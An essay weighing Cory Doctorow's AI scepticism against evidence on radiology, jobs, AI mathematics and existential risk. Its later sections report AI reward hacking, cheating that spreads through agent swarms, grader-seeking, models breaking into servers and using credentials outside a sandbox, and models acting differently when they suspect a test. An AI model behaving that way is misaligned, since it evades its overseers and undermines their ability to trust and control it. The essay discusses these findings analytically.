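Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Doctorow's claim about the technology has proved wrong, at least where Waymo operates. That doesn't mean driverless taxis make money, since the company still has to pay for cars, sensors, cleaning and depots.

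Radiology fits his argument better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82 to 45 percent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 percent. These drops are strong evidence that automation blindness affects even experts.

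But careful use of AI can save radiologists' time. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening scan. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to score the scans for risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers than with the usual two readings. A radiologist still read every scan, but the trial dropped the second reading where it was least likely to help, a possibility Doctorow's example leaves out.

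Hospitals have not fired most of their radiologists. Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Doctorow was right that AI would not replace radiologists, but his prediction that employers would fire them anyway has so far failed in radiology, the profession he used as his example.

### Layoffs and productivity

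In the July 2026 post, Doctorow wrote that AI's investors can get their money back only if employers fire millions of workers. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers blamed on AI, out of 1.2 million announced. That count may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to shareholders than blaming falling sales. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80 percent of their firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. The survey preceded the strongest models of 2026, so it may understate AI's current effect.

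Young workers may already be losing work to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to show that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers' employment held up. The decline seems to have come largely from employers hiring fewer beginners, which would not show up in a count of layoffs.

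Some employers used AI in place of workers, as Doctorow described, and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and a year later began hiring people again because quality had suffered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after it introduced a voice bot in 2025, then apologised and reversed the decision within weeks. Both cases support his claim that managers buy AI that cannot do the job, but they count somewhat against his idea that large firms can get away with worse service.

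Doctorow's strongest evidence that business AI doesn't work comes from Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant. In August 2026 Doctorow quoted Suresh as having seen "0% success in a year and a half" among large companies' AI projects. Suresh thinks executives lie about the failures because anyone who told the truth would embarrass colleagues and risk being fired. That may well explain some of the enthusiasm in company announcements. But Suresh also says most companies are terrible at running any kind of software project, so their failures are weak evidence about what AI can do.

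In the same post, Doctorow said "nothing would change" if a country lost its chatbots, and compared that with losing Office 365, mobile phones and John Deere tractors. He is surely right that losing the others would be far worse. But "nothing" was too strong even in August. Businesses were already paying billions of dollars a quarter for coding tools, and programmers who relied on them would have missed deadlines.

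### Word-guessing and mathematics

In *Textured* (18 September 2026), Doctorow called an LLM a "word-guessing program" but said he did not mean it as a dismissal. He found it remarkable that guessing words works so well, because it shows that human sentences are much more regular than people thought. But he argued that the method has hard limits. A man who can predict what his wife will say may still be unprepared for "I want a divorce" unless he has some theory of how she feels. An LLM "can't contain any of our future surprises", he wrote, because its makers train it on what people already know.

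In July 2026 Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerned when one set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by another. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

Doctorow's claim about surprises was wrong when he published it. He overlooks the difference between knowing some facts and knowing everything that follows from them. Mathematicians knew the rules of algebra for centuries without knowing that the conjecture was false. AI companies also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, so a model can learn methods that no one wrote down.

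OpenAI then announced in September that it had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as Gutiérrez and Wheeler (2026) report in *Math Vs Machine*. In October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000, so it made no progress on roughly nine in ten. That failure rate would be terrible for an accountant, but nobody has to redo a failed attempt at an open problem, so R in the formula is close to zero and the failures waste little beyond computing time.

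About 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. A computer check does not depend on the reader's expertise or attention, so automation blindness does not affect it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. People have to read the papers without such proofs, which is slower, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

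Doctorow dismissed these results as demos in November, and added that mathematicians can assess them but most other people cannot. Many mathematicians who have assessed them are shaken. Tao told the field's main congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", Scientific American reported. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, as saying after the October release, "They have annihilated my field of research". The results are real, though the companies certainly also use them to impress investors.

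Less dismissive skeptics have also had trouble keeping up with AI's progress. In August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and cited Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis among results that showed both their abilities and their limits. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November.

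### Vibe coding and what Doctorow still disputes

Doctorow has conceded much more about software. In June 2026 he called vibe coding for personal projects "useful and exciting", though he was deeply alarmed to see companies use it for software that other people depend on. In *Adversarial interoperability is a team sport* (October 2026), he described people with no special training using AI to remove advertising from smart televisions and revive devices that the manufacturer had disabled. The AI reads message boards and error logs and keeps trying fixes until the device works. Doctorow compared this with the years that the company Canonical spent making the Linux operating system easy to install. He called this use of AI good news but said that it doesn't solve the problem, since American law still makes it a crime to break a manufacturer's digital locks, with up to five years in prison.

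This is hard to reconcile with a rule Doctorow had proposed in July in *Discernment*, that chatbots can give useful information only to experts who can spot their mistakes. He therefore opposed using chatbots to teach, since students by definition cannot spot the mistakes. But someone who knows nothing about a television's software can see whether the advertisements have gone. A better rule would be that users need a reliable way to check the result, whether through expertise or some other means. The television's owner might still miss a security hole, so this rule needs to be applied as carefully to home-made software as to schoolwork.

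Doctorow's most durable objection is about work that other people will build on. In his July post on "accretive work", he borrowed the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's idea of canonization, which means turning a one-off result into something general, reusable and compatible with everything else. He accepted that AI can do "endless theorem-proving" but called it essentially useless for canonization. That is probably too strong, and he offered no test of it. Still, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid much more easily than it can judge whether a definition will be convenient for people who use it in ten years. An expert may take as long to judge the definition as to write it, which is the situation Doctorow assumed in his radiology example.

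Doctorow raised the same worry on 30 November when he asked where the next open-source developers will come from. AI models learned to program partly from decades of public code that people had cleaned up and maintained, often for little or no pay. If employers hire fewer young programmers, and hobbyists can get a working program without learning how it works, fewer people may learn to maintain that code. AI might take over the maintenance too, but a successful rewrite or a solved conjecture does not show that it can, because the quality of maintenance can only be judged over years.

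## His dismissal of existential risk, from The Rapture of the Nerds to 2026

Years before he wrote about AI companies, Doctorow was making fun of the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding and changes life beyond recognition. *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the comic novel he published with Charles Stross in 2012, is set after the singularity.

Most people in the novel have uploaded their minds to "the cloud", a fog of tiny computers built from the inner planets. About a billion have stayed on Earth in their bodies. Mike Godwin explains in Reason's *The Singularity as Farce* that minds in the cloud keep sending Earth designs for technologies that wreck whole industries and cultures, so the world government sets up "tech juries" to decide which ones people can handle. Huw, a Welshman who distrusts anything new, joins a jury hoping to vote no. He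 ends up in the cloud himself as humanity's unwilling ambassador and faces an alien civilisation whose jury decides whether to welcome new species or exterminate them.

The title compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven at the end of the world. Doctorow had already used the phrase, which he credited to the novelist Ken MacLeod, in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007). He wrote that people who believe in a fall from grace expect the world to get worse until it ends, while people who believe in progress also want an end point, so they imagine life improving until it can improve no further. Stross, who had once written about the singularity much less critically, said in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Lebkowsky and Stross, 2012), an online discussion of the novel, that he had slowly realised belief in the singularity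 had the same structure as Christian prophecies of the end times.

Doctorow included himself in the joke. Parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters. He said he was being funny about something he took seriously, and in the same discussion he described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt".

He took uploading seriously enough to think through its consequences. In SFBook's *Interview with Charles Stross & Cory Doctorow*, he reasoned that uploaded people could copy themselves and would never have to die, so they would soon outnumber everyone who had refused, and their way of life would prevail even if it was worse. The tech juries raise a question he still asks, about who decides what a new technology does to people. In KPBS's *You Don't Have To Be A 'Nerd,' But It Helps* (2012), Genevieve Valentine found the plot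 exhausting and Huw barely a character, but noticed that the subplots mostly set up long discussions of self-determination.

Doctorow told SFBook there was no point in treating the singularity as a technological prediction, and that he was more interested in why people believe in it. One reason he gave was that people who have always understood new technology before others grow older, meet some that makes no sense to them, and conclude that nobody can understand it. In November 2026, Doctorow recalled putting this to Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the singularity. Vinge "laughed and said I wasn't wrong".

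That may well explain why some people believe, but it has no bearing on whether machines will surpass people. It is also a poor explanation for the warnings of 2026, because many came from people who build and test the newest models for a living.

### Three claims about AI and danger

By 2023 Doctorow was much less ambivalent. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (June 2023), he wrote about a US Air Force colonel who told a conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator for obstructing its mission. The simulation never took place, and the colonel later called it a thought experiment. Doctorow thought the story had spread because it had a business model. A drone clever enough to see its operator as an obstacle is frightening but also an impressive weapon.

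Doctorow borrowed the technology critic Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a product as warnings and so helps to advertise it. For example, critics who accused Facebook of controlling people's minds were also telling advertisers that its ads worked.

Since then, Doctorow has usually made three claims together:

- LLMs have no goals and no inner life.
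- Warnings that AI could destroy humanity are criti-hype, which helps AI companies raise money.
- The real harm comes from the people and firms that use AI.

Each claim could be true without the others. A program with no inner life could still be dangerous, and a company could profit from a correct warning.

Doctorow has changed his mind most about the motives behind the warnings. In January 2024 he wrote about the colonel again and suggested that the man had been carried away by his own story. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (April 2026), Doctorow still called worry about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". By September the computer scientist Cal Newport had argued on Ed Zitron's podcast that AI executives are truly terrified, citing years of their words and actions. Doctorow accepted that some are, but said others exploit the fear.

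This version is more plausible but harder to refute. If an executive who warns of disaster can be either a believer or a cynic, no warning can count against the theory. The sacrifices a person makes by giving a warning are better evidence than the warning itself.

### What the warnings cost

An action helps to tell believers from cynics only if cynics would be less likely to take it. In terms of odds:

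Odds of sincerity after the action = odds before × P(action if sincere) ÷ P(action if cynical)

An executive risks very little by talking about extinction in an interview. A cynic might do it as readily as a believer, so the talk hardly changes the odds that the executive believes it.

Jacob Coxon gave up much more. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, Huamani (2026) reports, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that leaving cost him his shares, ten weeks before they began trading publicly. Someone who wanted to talk up the share price would have kept the shares.

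Coxon also denied Doctorow's theory directly. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should sound more frightened in public. His account of private conversations is hard to check, though Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)

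David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson's resignation is good evidence that he was unhappy with how OpenAI handled safety, but saying that a company's culture is broken is a narrower complaint than saying that AI threatens humanity.

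Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Urging safety-minded researchers to leave would be a strange way to advertise companies that compete hard to hire them. Bengio does have an interest, but a different one from the motive Doctorow describes. His project LawZero, which aims to build safe AI as a public good, attracts more support when people think other AI is dangerous.

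Executives' calls to slow down are weaker evidence. In September 2026, AP reported that chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such statements carry legal risk, as the lawsuit shows. But a company spending heavily to keep up with its rivals could also benefit if everyone had to stop at once, and Doctorow suspects that some executives want the government to arrange this. Anthropic would gain less than he might think, since it cannot cancel most of its infrastructure contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November.

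Doctorow makes a good point about Nvidia. Its customers' calls for a moratorium threatened its chip sales, and he says its chief executive then suddenly remembered that the chips ran ordinary "cloud software". But this also shows that a company can have a sales motive for playing down danger, which the idea of criti-hype leaves out.

### Why motives cannot settle the question

Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they sincerely but mistakenly expected Christ to return that October. An AI researcher's fear deserves more weight because the researcher has relevant knowledge, but people who work together can talk one another into a mistake. Doctorow thinks this has happened inside AI companies, and in *LLMs are real, AI is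 fake* (September 2026) he called their staff "unreliable narrators" of what their products can do.

A sales motive doesn't make a warning false either. Doctorow sells a book that warns about the AI bubble, but company accounts and share prices are still the right evidence for judging the bubble.

AI companies also didn't invent the fear. The science writer Philip Ball makes a claim close to Doctorow's in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, whose summary describes the idea that AI will destroy humanity as a story imposed by the industry. But in the 2012 discussion of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, three years before OpenAI was founded, the host Jon Lebkowsky described a "common fear" that a superintelligence would "stomp us like bugs". Companies may have spread the idea and profited from it, but that doesn't settle whether it is true.

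### Danger without a mind

In *The Claude Delusion* (September 2026), Doctorow compared AI-generated text to a sunset, in which a religious person sees colours that God chose and an atheist sees beauty that nobody intended. He took the atheist's view of chatbots, writing that they "cannot form intent" and that people who talk to them hallucinate the person on the other side. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* he argued that, just as no horse will "foal a locomotive", adding chips and data to a word-guessing program won't produce a superintelligence.

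Doctorow may be right that LLMs have no inner life, but locomotives replaced horses at a great deal of work without being alive. Stross made a similar point in the 2012 discussion (Newcomb, 2012). He said real AI might resemble human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull, though both fly.

For safety, the important question is whether a system keeps choosing actions that bring some result closer, and finds another way when something blocks it. This doesn't require an inner life, since a chess program does it without wanting to win. In an even better example, from Doctorow's 2023 post, a programmer rewarded a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, for avoiding collisions, but its only collision sensor was on the front. The robot learned to drive backwards, battering the furniture and itself while the sensor recorded nothing. Doctorow called this "reward hacking", which means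 earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

His description of corporations weakens the argument further. In April 2026 he called them "artificial lifeforms" that have escaped human control and endanger humanity's survival. A corporation has no mind apart from the people in it, so if it can pursue profit dangerously, an artificial system does not need to be conscious to be dangerous.

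When OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, Doctorow said they were imitating human hackers in their training data. A model that imitates hackers can do as much harm as one that intends to, and the behavior can spread to other models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reported experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

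Companies also train models by rewarding successful answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examined the effect of that training on versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Training had made them seek approval from whoever graded them, which is a goal in the practical sense, whether or not anything inside the model wants it. The run included no safety training, so the result shows how such a tendency can develop but is weaker evidence about the models that companies sell.

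### Pascal's wager and the distraction argument

After sharing a stage with Bengio in Montreal in April 2026, Doctorow compared Bengio's case for precautions to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they lose little if he doesn't exist and gain eternal bliss if he does. Doctorow asked how anyone would know when the AI version of the bet had been lost. By his count, people had already spent $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike machine, and Altman wanted $2 trillion or $3 trillion more.

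This argument works against investors who keep paying for a superintelligence that never arrives. But Bengio was arguing for measures to reduce the risk, and someone who wants to halt AI development would gladly stop the spending Doctorow complains about.

The comparison with Pascal's wager also fails because of the probabilities involved. Pascal's argument needs almost no evidence, since any chance of an infinite reward is enough. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise eternal bliss and that the wager gives no reason to choose among them. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety (2026) reported Hubinger's personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent. That figure could be far too high, but engineers commonly plan for floods with a 1 percent chance in a given year. Anyone who rejects the precautions must argue that the probability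 is very low, or that the precautions would cost too much or not work.

Doctorow's claims about the harm that people and firms already do with AI are better supported. In 2023 he described banks, employers and parole boards that hide discrimination behind an algorithm, because many people assume that mathematics can't be racist. He added that Congress would not stop such abuses while it was busy preventing "robot overlords". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether worry about existential risk reduces worry about present harms. In its survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Doctorow could still be right about Congress, because legislators have less time than survey respondents.

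The two worries can also overlap. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the future without any machine seizing power. Companies and governments would hand more and more work to AI until they no longer needed people enough to listen to them. Doctorow's reverse centaurs would fit easily into the early stages of that process.

Doctorow ended his post about Bengio by saying that he wants to build open, auditable technology to break the power of corporations, and that if an "evil god" still threatened afterwards, he would help to fight it. He and Bengio could work together on such technology now, but leaving the "evil god" until later makes sense only to someone who thinks there is plenty of time. Coxon says that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

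### What tests of current models can show

Doctorow and many safety researchers are closer in their views of present models than their language suggests. Hubinger judges current models low-risk. Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Testers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

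That is a large improvement, unless the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Doctorow could reply that the model is only repeating phrases about tests from its training data. Even so, if the model behaves better when it produces those phrases, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

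The larger disagreement is about future models. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just below human level. He was answering Pinker, a psychologist, but his argument also applies to Doctorow's horse-and-locomotive analogy. It is a reason to think very capable AI is more likely, but it doesn't show that people would lose control of it.

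Nobody yet knows whether the tendencies these tests look for will fade as training improves, or whether stronger models will get better at hiding them. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Doctorow has not said what a model would have to do for him to take the danger seriously.
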